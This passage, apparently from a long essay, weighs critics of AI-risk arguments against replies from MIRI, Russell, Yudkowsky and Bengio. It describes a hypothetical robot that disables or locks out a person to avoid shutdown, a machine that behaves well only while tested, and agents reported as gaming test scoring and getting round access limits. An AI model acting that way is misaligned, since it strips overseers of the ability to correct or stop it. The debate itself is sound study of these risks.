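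Kelly's point still matters. If Machine B understands people badly, it may be easy to outwit despite its planning, and a high average would hide this. There may also never be a day when AI becomes smarter than us. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions. By the same reasoning, though, a machine could become dangerous while it was still worse than a child at many things, so whether AI matches people across the board is the wrong test for when to worry.

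### Do trade-offs bind machines?

Felten showed that a superintelligence is conceivable, but Kelly could still be right that nobody will build one because every gain in one ability weakens another. The writer Erik Hoel developed this into a more general principle that improving one of our abilities usually makes others worse. For example, more attention might mean worse memory.

Kaura argued that the limits on human brains are mostly biological. A bigger brain uses more energy and produces more heat, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would help, but ours are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. *plenty of room above us*, a chapter written by proponents, likewise treats the human level as an accident of slow neurons and narrow birth canals rather than a natural plateau. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting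 along in groups, so much of what our brains do has little to do with science or engineering. Even if a machine had to give up some abilities, it could start with those.

Kelly's maxim holds when the budget is fixed. In the table above, the human has 18 points in total, and a machine with the same 18 points could not dominate the human however it spread them. A machine with 27 points could score 9 in every column. A family car is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than a horse and carries more. To show that no machine could dominate people, Kelly would need to show that machines face a budget similar to ours, and he gave no evidence of this.

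Kaura also noted that human mental abilities tend to correlate positively, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mostly compete. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give such correlations less weight. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several separate intelligences, and they add that a correlation found in one species needn't hold in a machine, so I.Q. tests may be informative about a person's wider abilities but not about an AI's. This second point means that neither correlations nor trade-offs among human abilities can show whether an AI's abilities will rise together or compete.

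A general system doesn't need to be the best at everything itself, because it can use specialist programs as people use calculators. Specialists do usually beat generalists, and a dedicated chess program will probably beat a general system of the same size at chess, but the general system can use that program. Kaura expected people to build such a generalist because someone would have to make sense of what all the specialist systems produced. Kelly's comparison with the industrial revolution overlooks the same point. No single machine outdoes a person at every physical task, but a factory owner doesn't need one to put people out of work.

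One of Kaura's readers accepted most of this but still thought the question important, because it affects the speed of a takeoff. If a mind is one simple general method, somebody might find that method and gain a sudden lead. If it is a complicated bundle of specialised parts, developers would have to improve the parts separately, no single AI could easily redesign all of itself, and progress would be gradual and spread across many systems. Kelly's second heresy is therefore a better argument against a fast takeoff than against superintelligence.

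### Chollet and the "no free lunch" theorem

In the essay to which MIRI published Yudkowsky's reply, Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this from the "no free lunch" theorem. According to AISafety.info's summary of the theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible learning tasks. An algorithm that beats chance on some sequences has to do worse than chance on others.

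We can see why with three coin flips, which have eight possible sequences of heads and tails. Each outcome of the first two flips begins two of these sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails. Any rule that predicts the third flip from the first two will be right about one and wrong about the other, so every rule, however clever, is right about four of the eight sequences.

The theorem is true, but it gives every sequence equal importance. Yudkowsky explained why this matters using Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for predicting a coin that may be biased. It assumes at the start that every degree of bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this chance of landing heads:

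(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the answer is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3.

Laplace's rule does predict some sequences better only by predicting others worse, and we can calculate how much worse. There are 32 possible sequences of five flips. A predictor who thinks they are all equally likely gives each one a probability of 1/32. Laplace's rule distributes the probability differently.

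| Five flips | Number of sequences | Laplace's probability for each | Equal probability for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2 | 1/6 | 1/32 |
| Four of one, one of the other | 10 | 1/30 | 1/32 |
| Three of one, two of the other | 20 | 1/60 | 1/32 |

Compared with treating all 32 sequences as equally likely, Laplace's rule gives much more probability to the two uniform sequences and about half as much to each of the 20 most mixed ones. This policy would be slightly bad if all 32 sequences were equally common, but it is excellent in a world that contains biased coins. Someone who treated all sequences as equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still give the next flip an even chance of being tails.

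Our world is full of regularities like the biased coin, so some methods work better in it than others. Yudkowsky arranged four predictors from less to more general. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one coin and useless for most others. Laplace's rule will learn the bias of any coin. A person can do that and also notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. The most general is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer could generate and favours the simpler ones, though no real computer could run it. Yudkowsky accepted that none of these is absolutely general, but each copes with a wider range of what the world actually produces than the one before.

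This answers the theorem, and others reached the same conclusion. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one participant defended Chollet by saying that no intelligent algorithm beats random search on most problems. Another replied that this describes random data, and that a superintelligence only has to outperform people in this universe. The defender had also observed that random search is the only general intelligence if "general" means able to handle every possible problem. The theorem uses the word in that sense, which is far from what anyone fears.

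Chollet also had evidence that didn't depend on the theorem. He asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days, since human brains come with built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes. Yudkowsky compared those expectations to a Laplace predictor that starts out as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, and so gives heads a 73% chance. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the predictor's estimate falls to about 13% after a thousand flips. Built-in expectations slow a learner down without necessarily stopping it. He allowed that the part of our brain that controls movement might be less flexible, but he saw no reason why a machine's should be.

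Chollet also cited children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that children have nearly always had other people around, so evolution did not select for minds that could develop without them. The example is much better evidence about how people learn than about how a machine must learn.

Chollet's argument still leaves a practical question about how hard it is to generalise. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another LessWrong post, called the theorems uninteresting because an intelligence only has to perform well in most environments. But it raised the possibility that generalising might be very hard, which would also explain the blind spots of companies and governments. No theorem settles that question. Some limits apply to every mind, as another of Kaura's readers pointed out. For example, any method that sorts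 a list by comparing pairs of items needs roughly N log N comparisons for N items in the worst case, and nobody can learn more from noisy data than the data contain. These limits stop a machine from being all-powerful, but they don't show how far below them people are.

### A single number for every mind

If some weighting of problems is better than treating them all equally, we could in principle choose one and give every mind a score. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

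Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

An agent that does well in many environments scores higher than a specialist, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out because the formula weights environments unequally. The formula therefore refutes the strongest version of Kelly's claim, that "smarter" cannot mean anything definite. It is less useful for comparing actual minds, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score. The formula also doesn't account for how long an agent takes to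 think, which matters a great deal in practice.

A deeper weakness is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, and agent P earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Q earns 0.4 and 0.9. In one language, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. P then scores 0.119 and Q scores 0.078. In another language the lengths are swapped, so P scores 0.053 and Q scores 0.125. Changing the language is enough to reverse the ranking of the two agents.

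The choice of language matters less for a predictor such as Solomonoff induction, because it has only a limited effect on how much evidence the predictor needs to become accurate. More evidence doesn't reduce the effect of that choice on an intelligence score. Legg and Hutter replaced the arbitrary choice of which abilities count with an arbitrary choice of language. Their choice is more principled, but it doesn't produce a ranking that every reasonable person would have to accept.

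### Scores for today's models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same objection to any attempt to score today's AI. We would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters and combine the results. One method, "Model X", might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be a Model Y that was about as plausible and gave a very different answer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that no person does. Language models, for example, can score above the human average on I.Q. tests without being able to handle most real situations flexibly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution both camps that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people do, and that an excellent test score doesn't show broad ability.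 They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and machines work differently, which supports Kelly's forecast. But they infer this from the differences in design, and particular gaps can close quickly.

Researchers still give models single scores, with good reason. Cunningham and colleagues used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate whether AI can sustain its own acceleration. A single score works well if models that do better on one test usually do better on the others. But that pattern holds among models, and we can infer very little from it about how models compare with people. Suppose three successive models score (3, 2, 1), (6, 4, 2) and (9, 6, 3) on three abilities. These scores fall exactly on a line, so one factor explains all the variation between the models, and any sensible index will rank them correctly. A human who scores (7, 5, 6) is not on that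 line. The third model is ahead of the human on two abilities and behind on the other, and we can't tell from an index built on the models' scores which of them is smarter.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence can't grow exponentially if it has no linear order, but economists can measure something else. Cunningham and colleagues measured how efficiently developers train models, and used Epoch's index only as an intermediate step in the calculation. If Epoch had chosen units half the size, the 6.5 index points in that calculation would have become 13 and the 9% gain per point would have become 4.5%, so the product would still have been about 0.6. The result doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the index tracking the abilities that make an AI useful for research, and a model could gain many points by improving at other things.

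## Which critics attacked the misaligned-optimizer argument itself?

Of the six critics, Cegłowski attacked the misaligned-optimizer argument at length and Brooks did so in a short passage, while Kelly accepted part of the practical advice drawn from it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who were not among the six, attacked it more directly in 2018 and 2019 respectively. Russell answered both.

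### Cegłowski's six premises

In the text of his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski began with the physicists who checked, before the first atomic bomb test, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They found a satisfactory margin of safety, and he thought they were entitled to their confidence because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He then set out the premises that he thought Bostrom's argument about AI needed:

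1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, though very complicated, arrangement of matter, which people could in principle copy in electronics.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law stops them at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could move to a new design without years of relearning.
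6. Whatever goals an AI has, it will want to improve itself.

Cegłowski said that the six premises together lead to disaster. But they imply only that a machine would quickly become very intelligent, because none of them is about what it would do to people. He added the missing premise soon afterwards, when he said that without careful tuning an AI's values have no reason to resemble ours. He also described the remedy he thought proponents wanted, a "moral fixed point", meaning a set of values that stays the same through thousands of rounds of self-improvement.

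He was therefore attacking the misaligned-optimizer argument combined with a fast intelligence explosion. The last two premises are mostly about the explosion, and someone who rejects them can still worry about a powerful system with the wrong goal.

MIRI praised Cegłowski's summary but corrected its sixth premise, because Bostrom called self-improvement only a useful step towards many goals. A single AI that did not try to improve itself would therefore refute Cegłowski's version but not Bostrom's.

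### His objections and MIRI's answers

#### Complex motivations

Cegłowski's most direct objection was to the orthogonality thesis. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motivations, so he didn't believe that a mind able to discuss Shakespeare would care only about paperclips. He thought a paperclip maximizer would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. He illustrated this with a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs when it learns that its purpose is to pass the butter.

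MIRI replied that a complicated system can serve a simple goal, as a corporation does when it tries to maximize its net present value. An agent that judges plans only by how many paperclips it expects from them will build a paperclip factory rather than write poetry, no matter how well someone argues for the poetry.

MIRI is right that this combination is possible. But Cegłowski was making a claim about what is likely, and he may be right. Developers mostly train AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing down one goal, so a system could easily end up with a jumble of motives. That wouldn't make it safe because, as MIRI pointed out, complicated goals needn't be humane, and a system with many odd goals can also have reasons to keep running and gather resources.

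#### The idle roommate

The smartest person Cegłowski had ever met was a roommate who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. He concluded that an intelligent AI might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies, and might not want to improve itself or conquer anything.

An idle superintelligence is possible, but that possibility follows from the orthogonality thesis, which Cegłowski rejected. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, some geniuses will be idle. MIRI took Cegłowski's example of his roommate as a hopeful sign that people could build AI systems with limited aims, but it doubted that companies would choose to, because a system that only played *World of Warcraft* would not be profitable.

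Cegłowski's example of his lazy roommate is even less reassuring because developers choose which systems to sell. If a company trains a hundred systems and ninety-nine are lazy, it will sell the other one. He described a safer kind of machine but gave no reason to expect developers to choose it.

#### Hawking's cat and the emus

Cegłowski's story about Hawking and the cat carrier was partly about an AI's lack of a body, but he also thought that a far more intelligent being may not understand us, just as we can't think like a cat. He added that even Einstein, whom he described as burly, would have had to use brute force on a cat because his intelligence wouldn't have helped.

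MIRI answered that people are much easier to influence than cats because we cooperate and act on abstract ideas, so someone can persuade, hire or blackmail us through text alone. This seems right, and a machine trained on human writing would start out knowing far more about people than Hawking knew about cats. Still, people often fail to persuade each other, so the reply shows that an AI could have influence, but not that it would get its way.

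Cegłowski next cited the Australian army's attempt in the 1930s to massacre emus on behalf of struggling farmers. The soldiers had machine guns mounted on trucks, but the birds scattered and avoided pitched battles, and the army lost.

MIRI replied that repeated encounters favour the more adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Researchers have also developed male mosquitoes that father only sons. The sons inherit the gene responsible, so females become rarer each generation and the species could die out.

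The emus won one campaign, which is weak evidence that they could survive a determined effort to get rid of them. But the example does cast doubt on scenarios in which a superintelligence wins at the first attempt. A failed attempt would warn people, which matters a lot if the argument assumes they get only one chance.

#### "Slavic pessimism"

Cegłowski's gloomiest objection was that we can't build anything right, not even a secure webcam. Ethereum tried to turn contract law into software, and attackers had recently exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars from a project built on it. He didn't see how programmers could write a flawless moral code for a machine that keeps redesigning itself.

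MIRI called this "a good reason not to try to do that". It wanted researchers to avoid any plan that requires solving ethics or getting everything right the first time. They could instead give systems limited tasks, keep their side effects small, and design them to accept correction.

The objection is sound, but it supports the misaligned-optimizer argument that Cegłowski was attacking. If engineers can't get complicated software right, they probably can't specify an AI's goals correctly either, which is the argument's fourth premise. His pessimism is a good reason to doubt a proposed solution, but it would make the danger less worrying only if engineers were also too incompetent to build a very capable machine. Software can be powerful and still full of mistakes.

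#### Objections about speed

Cegłowski's other substantive objections mostly concern how quickly an AI could improve. He pointed out that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the process until he is the best neurosurgeon in history. He thought an AI might be just as interconnected as a brain. MIRI answered that software differs from brains in this respect, because a program that finds a more efficient way to do its arithmetic can install the change, restart and run faster.

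He also expected an AI to need a long childhood, because it would have to learn from people and events at their own pace. MIRI replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, and Britain's National Health Service sees about that many people in 3.6 hours. A year of its data would therefore contain nearly 50,000 years of medical experience. This shows that machines can learn from many events at once. But a system that only reads records can't try a different treatment and see what happens, so Cegłowski's point still holds for anything that requires experiments.

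Maciej Cegłowski also objected that intelligence belongs to a civilization more than to an individual. He said Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip again. MIRI thought this favoured machines, since one computer can pass a new skill to all the others immediately, and they could start from everything humanity already knows.

Finally, Cegłowski observed that recent successes came from using huge amounts of data to train fairly simple neural networks, which have no obvious part for a machine to adjust to make itself smarter. MIRI granted that this might be true, but it wanted to start safety research early whether or not self-improving machines were close.

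In the rest of his talk, he compared believers in AI risk to a cult. This criticism isn't specific to one version of the argument, since people can believe any of them for bad reasons.

### Kelly's concession and Brooks's objection

Kelly ended his essay by admitting that he could be wrong. He still thought superhuman AI was very unlikely, but he agreed with OpenAI and others who worried about it that "we should engineer friendly AIs" and work out how to give them lasting values that match ours.

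He didn't want this danger to guide science or policy. An asteroid strike would also be catastrophic, he wrote, so people should support the B612 Foundation, which works to protect the Earth from asteroids. But they shouldn't let the possibility govern their work on climate change or city planning.

Two years later, Russell used an asteroid to make the opposite point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found a large one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. Kelly saw no evidence of an asteroid on the way, whereas Russell thought the world was already devoting huge resources to building ever more capable machines, with very little thought about what would happen if it succeeded.

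Kelly's concession means he accepted the fourth premise, at least in part, because nobody would need to work out how to give a machine good values if it would have them anyway. He disputed the first premise, that people will build a machine capable enough for its values to matter so much.

Brooks disputed the argument's premises about goals. In 2017 he objected that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing, which Russell called the most explicit critique of the orthogonality thesis. Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems but would have no reason to avoid causing them if its objective left them out. Similarly, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

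Russell's reply works for any machine with a fixed objective. Brooks's objection would be stronger against a machine whose goal is to do what people want, such as the robot in the off-switch game, because understanding the trouble it was causing would change what it did. But Brooks would need a reason to expect engineers to build that kind of machine, and understanding people doesn't by itself give a machine that goal.

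### Pinker's two arguments

Pinker made the fullest attack from outside the AI profession. His Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, contains two separate arguments.

The first objection is that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. Pinker wrote that people confuse intelligence with motivation because the two come together in *Homo sapiens*, a product of competitive natural selection. He argued that a system people design could just as easily resemble the shmoos from the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which cheerfully barbecue themselves for humans to eat. He added that nobody worries about jet planes swooping down to seize our cattle, even though they fly better than eagles.

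This is a good argument against the belief that any intelligent machine will want power for its own sake. It doesn't affect instrumental convergence, as Muehlhauser pointed out when Pinker made a similar argument on Edge in 2014. Russell gave the same reply in 2019, writing that even if engineers leave out desires such as self-preservation, the machine will acquire them "as subgoals of any objective we do build in".

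Pinker's second argument attacks the misaligned-optimizer argument itself. He described the "Value Alignment Problem", in which a machine pursues a goal literally, at the expense of everything else. For example, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He called such scenarios self-refuting because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but unable to understand a simple instruction. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build an intelligent machine and forget to include them.

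Pinker is probably right that a very intelligent machine would understand what people meant. But his first argument, that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, creates a problem for his second. A machine could know exactly what its designers intended and not want to do it. The worry is about which goal training gives the machine, and understanding English well doesn't determine that goal. Stories about genies and literal-minded robots encourage this misunderstanding by making the danger look like a failure to follow an instruction.

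His point about testing is more serious. Companies do test products before giving them large responsibilities, and testing would catch many bad goals. But it would be less reliable for a machine capable enough to recognise the test and behave well until it was over, a possibility Bostrom raised with his example of a machine that calculates digits of pi.

Pinker also quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. Pinker took this to mean that AI developers would deal with safety as a matter of course. Russell thought they should, but weren't. In his 2019 article, he wrote that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail and finding ways to prevent those failures. He thought the standard way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective to optimize, was itself the failure.

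### LeCun, Zador and the coffee robot

On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on a *Scientific American* blog. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that AI never needed a survival instinct because it didn't evolve. They noted that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies.

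The article had the same gap as Pinker's first argument, and Elliot Olds pointed it out on LeCun's Facebook page. The transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, begins with Olds telling LeCun that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, and that he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

Russell then described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He used a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to earn as much reward as it can. In it, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot will always press the button, however unlikely the person is to switch the robot off, and that this requires "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

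#### What a safeguard does

LeCun answered that people would add safeguards to the objective. To test this with invented numbers, suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off first. The designers add a penalty of 10 for harming anyone. The robot can lock the door, which keeps the person away from its switch without hurting them.

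| Action | Expected score with no safeguard | Expected score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person | 1 | −9 |
| Lock the door | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty for hurting people, disabling the person and locking the door score equally well, and both score higher than leaving the person alone. The penalty stops the robot from hurting anyone, as LeCun said it would, but the robot now locks the door because nobody thought to penalise that. The designers can add another penalty, and the robot will look for another way. Richard Mallah made this objection in the thread, saying that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they get it right.

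Zador objected to the original example for a different reason, arguing that killing people is risky because others will retaliate. If disabling the person carried a 5% chance that someone would stop the robot before it delivered the coffee, the robot would score 0.95 by doing so and would do better to leave the person alone. Russell answered that he had only described the best action in his own model, and he compared Zador's reply to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3.

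Russell showed that a machine without emotions can have a reason to attack people, and Zador showed that this reason can easily disappear. But retaliation deters a robot less the more powerful it is. Zador said that an all-powerful robot could protect itself harmlessly, for instance by putting a force field around its switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

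#### LeCun's five answers

LeCun gave five reasons why the coffee robot shouldn't worry anyone. The first was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct, and the same is true of an AI that has finished making 10 paperclips. But it doesn't rule out self-protection while the robot is still working, or if its job never ends.

His second answer was that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build open-ended objectives without safeguards, and his third was that they would have to be incompetent not to include a way to add new safeguards later. He compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes. He also expected machines to be easier to control than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas societies can influence people only through education and laws.

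Cegłowski thought engineers couldn't secure a webcam, which conflicts with LeCun's view that omitting a crucial safeguard would take extraordinary stupidity. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

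The example also supports LeCun, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective. But its software could not resist the change. The misaligned-optimizer argument is about a system that understands that a new objective would stop it from achieving its current one, and that can act to prevent the change. LeCun's third answer therefore assumes that people will be able to correct the machine, which is the point in dispute.

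LeCun's fourth answer was that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. This is less reassuring for software that can copy itself than for a machine in one known building.

LeCun's fifth point was that a machine designed only to neutralise another would always win if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Specialised machines do usually win at games such as chess, but a guard has to anticipate anything a general machine might try, so it can't be very specialised. Russell said he found this solution terrifying. LeCun replied that the guards would be like police with authority only over AI systems.

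He also suggested that a similarly powerful AI could set the objectives of the first. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, for example, and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio pointed out, however, that if the discriminator stays fixed while the first network optimizes against it, the first network ends up producing a single output that the discriminator happens to favour. An AI judge would also have blind spots, and a capable system would be rewarded for finding them.

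#### How far they agreed

Late in the thread, LeCun said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective people couldn't change.

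Bengio thought they might also differ in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell. If failure killed everyone, the remaining 0.1% would amount to roughly eight million expected deaths.

Bengio also worried that power was growing. When only humans with little power made mistakes, the damage stayed limited and local. A more powerful agent with the same misaligned goal can do more harm and leave people less time to react. This is the best reply to LeCun's confidence in correcting problems as they arise, because that approach works only if the early mistakes are survivable.

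### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker addressed instrumental convergence in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded conversation. He accepted the orthogonality thesis, which he called a "fancy-schmancy" name for David Hume's distinction between our goals and our reasoning. But he thought it was a fallacy to say that every intelligent system must try to survive. His examples were his iPhone, which doesn't resist when he drops it in the toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings because its goal is the survival of the colony.

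The iPhone is a poor example because it doesn't plan. The bee is a better one, and it refutes the claim that every goal-directed system protects itself. But Bostrom's claim was weaker and is compatible with the bee. Survival is useful to an agent when it helps with the agent's goal, and the bee's death helps the colony more than its survival would.

Pinker repeated that nobody gives even a simple product a single goal, since a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell answered that the paperclip maximizer was a thought experiment about a "superoptimizer" with the wrong objective, and that Bostrom didn't consider it one of the likelier ways for humanity to end. Russell thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean always behaving as we would wish, which removes the problem by definition.

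Pinker also objected to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. By that reasoning, he said, we should prepare for toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. He worried that fear of AI could lead people to abandon a useful technology, as he thought fear of accidents had done with nuclear power. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic killer gerbils, someone ought to ask whether that was a good idea. He thought people had instead lost the benefits of nuclear power by paying too little attention to its risks before Chernobyl.

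Pinker's objection is good against anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but Russell didn't rely on one. He thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive by the end of the century, and that the usual way of building it was unsafe.

### "Inaccessible to experiment"

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because he found it fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with 2016 technology. MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was a huge problem. It compared the subject to aircraft design, which relies more on theory than building sandcastles does because a failed test can kill the pilot. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* was still quoting Cegłowski's line in June 2026.

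By then, people could test parts of the argument. LeCun had said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but by 2025 companies were selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks on computers. In tests and real incidents during 2025 and 2026, some of these agents exploited flaws in how tests were scored, got round access restrictions, and acted on computer systems outside the limits their operators had set. These cases are good evidence that developers find it hard to specify what they want, and that a system can work around a restriction without malice. They are weaker evidence that most capable systems will try to gain power, because researchers designed some of the tests to provoke bad behaviour, and the agents were usually trying to get a better result on a particular task. Developers could also stop the agents once they noticed, as LeCun had predicted, but the argument's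 most alarming claim is about systems that people can't stop.

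## Did the case for AI risk change its claims when challenged?

The case for AI risk did change in several places, but proponents made many of the changes before the critics published in 2016 and 2017. Most of the changes don't show people defending a fixed conclusion with whatever argument they had left. Proponents have the hardest time answering that charge on speed. In January 2017, MIRI's reply to Cegłowski treated its concern as depending partly on a very fast intelligence explosion, and other proponents have since kept the concern without relying on one.

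One version of the charge is that proponents equivocate by using a word in two senses within a single argument. The other is that they abandon a claim when somebody refutes it and carry on with a different one.

### Who made the charge?

The six critics made only part of the charge that the case for AI risk changed its claims when challenged. Brooks complained that nobody could refute claims about a technology with no known limits, which is a complaint about whether the claims can be tested. Cegłowski did not accuse anyone of changing their story either. The first objection in his talk on Idle Words, the "argument from wooly definitions", was that nobody can define general intelligence except by pointing to ourselves, so we can't know whether it is a quantity anyone could maximize. He suggested that it might be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter than a person might be crippled by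 despair.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore came closer in 2015, in a long online argument about a paper he had written. He attacked stories in which engineers tell an AI to make people happy and it wires up the pleasure centres of their brains. He thought an AI able to ignore everything it knew about the instruction would make similar blunders everywhere, and so be too incompetent to threaten anyone.

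These stories assume that the engineers did their best and the AI still went wrong. Loosemore said it would therefore be "a bait-and-switch" if he proposed a fix and his opponents replied that programmers might not use it. He had a point, because retreating from "careful engineers will probably fail" to "careless engineers might fail" gives up most of what made the argument alarming.

One participant answered that the stories were only illustrations. Engineers could guard against any particular disaster, but there would be many others nobody had thought of. This position is consistent but hard to refute, because no list of fixes can count against it. Loosemore replied that his proposal dealt with the whole class of disasters, because each of them required an AI that couldn't use context.

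Another participant made the same charge against Loosemore, a sceptic, by describing four ways his design might go wrong and predicting his answer to each. One predicted answer was "That's not what I meant", the phrase that best captures the charge. Another was that the AI wouldn't do something so dumb.

### Which changes should count?

People with a good case also revise it, so revision alone tells us little. It helps to separate four kinds of change.

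| Change | What the proponent does | What should happen to their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out that the critic misread the claim | Nothing |
| Addition | Offers a further argument that doesn't rely on the first | It should rise |
| Trimming | Drops a premise that the argument never needed | Little or nothing |
| Replacement | Gives up a premise that failed and puts another in its place | It should usually fall |

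The evidence fully supports the sceptics only if someone replaced one argument with another and remained just as confident. Even then, there is an innocent explanation if the new argument is both strong and new to the person making it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI causes a catastrophe through a sudden intelligence explosion, and a 20% chance that it causes one through a gradual loss of control. If the two are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If new evidence cuts the chance of the explosion route to 5%, the total should fall to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%, and someone who still says 44% is not responding to the evidence.

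Someone who had only ever considered the explosion would have started at 30%. If they lower that to 5%, but discover the gradual argument at about the same time and give it a 27% chance, their total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.73, or about 31%. Their confidence has hardly changed, and they have done nothing wrong. To tell the two people apart, we need to know when each first took the gradual route seriously.

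### Does "intelligence" mean two things?

The word "intelligent" changes meaning in this argument: a strong chess program is intelligent, and anything intelligent can hold a conversation, so a strong chess program can hold a conversation. The first premise is true if "intelligent" means skilled at something difficult, but the second is true only if it means having the broad abilities of a person.

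In MIRI's reply, Matthew Graves took Cegłowski to be accusing proponents of this trick, a stronger charge than Cegłowski had made. Graves agreed that a lot of "low-grade futurism" was guilty of it, but he knew of no example in Bostrom. He accepted that the best arguments use vague terms. But people can use a vague word consistently throughout an argument, as they can with "tall," which has no exact boundary. Graves thought the debate would hardly change if everyone stopped using phrases like "general intelligence" and described what they meant instead.

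One test of the argument is to replace the word "intelligence" and see whether the steps still connect. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book, quotes a version of the intelligence explosion argument that the philosopher David Chalmers wrote without that word. In his version, people can build systems that are better at programming than people are, and those systems can build even better programmers. Programming ability goes together with various other reasoning abilities, so those abilities will explode too unless something prevents it.

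The explosion argument is valid under either wording, so it isn't an equivocation. But the new wording makes it much easier to see the premise that better programming has to bring better strategy, persuasion or engineering with it. When a single word covers all of these abilities, a reader may not notice this premise, which is one of the argument's less certain ones. MIRI listed it among five questions that decide whether an explosion is likely, asking whether the other abilities might "lag far behind". Graves was therefore too quick to say that the wording makes little difference.

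### Müller and Cannon's objection

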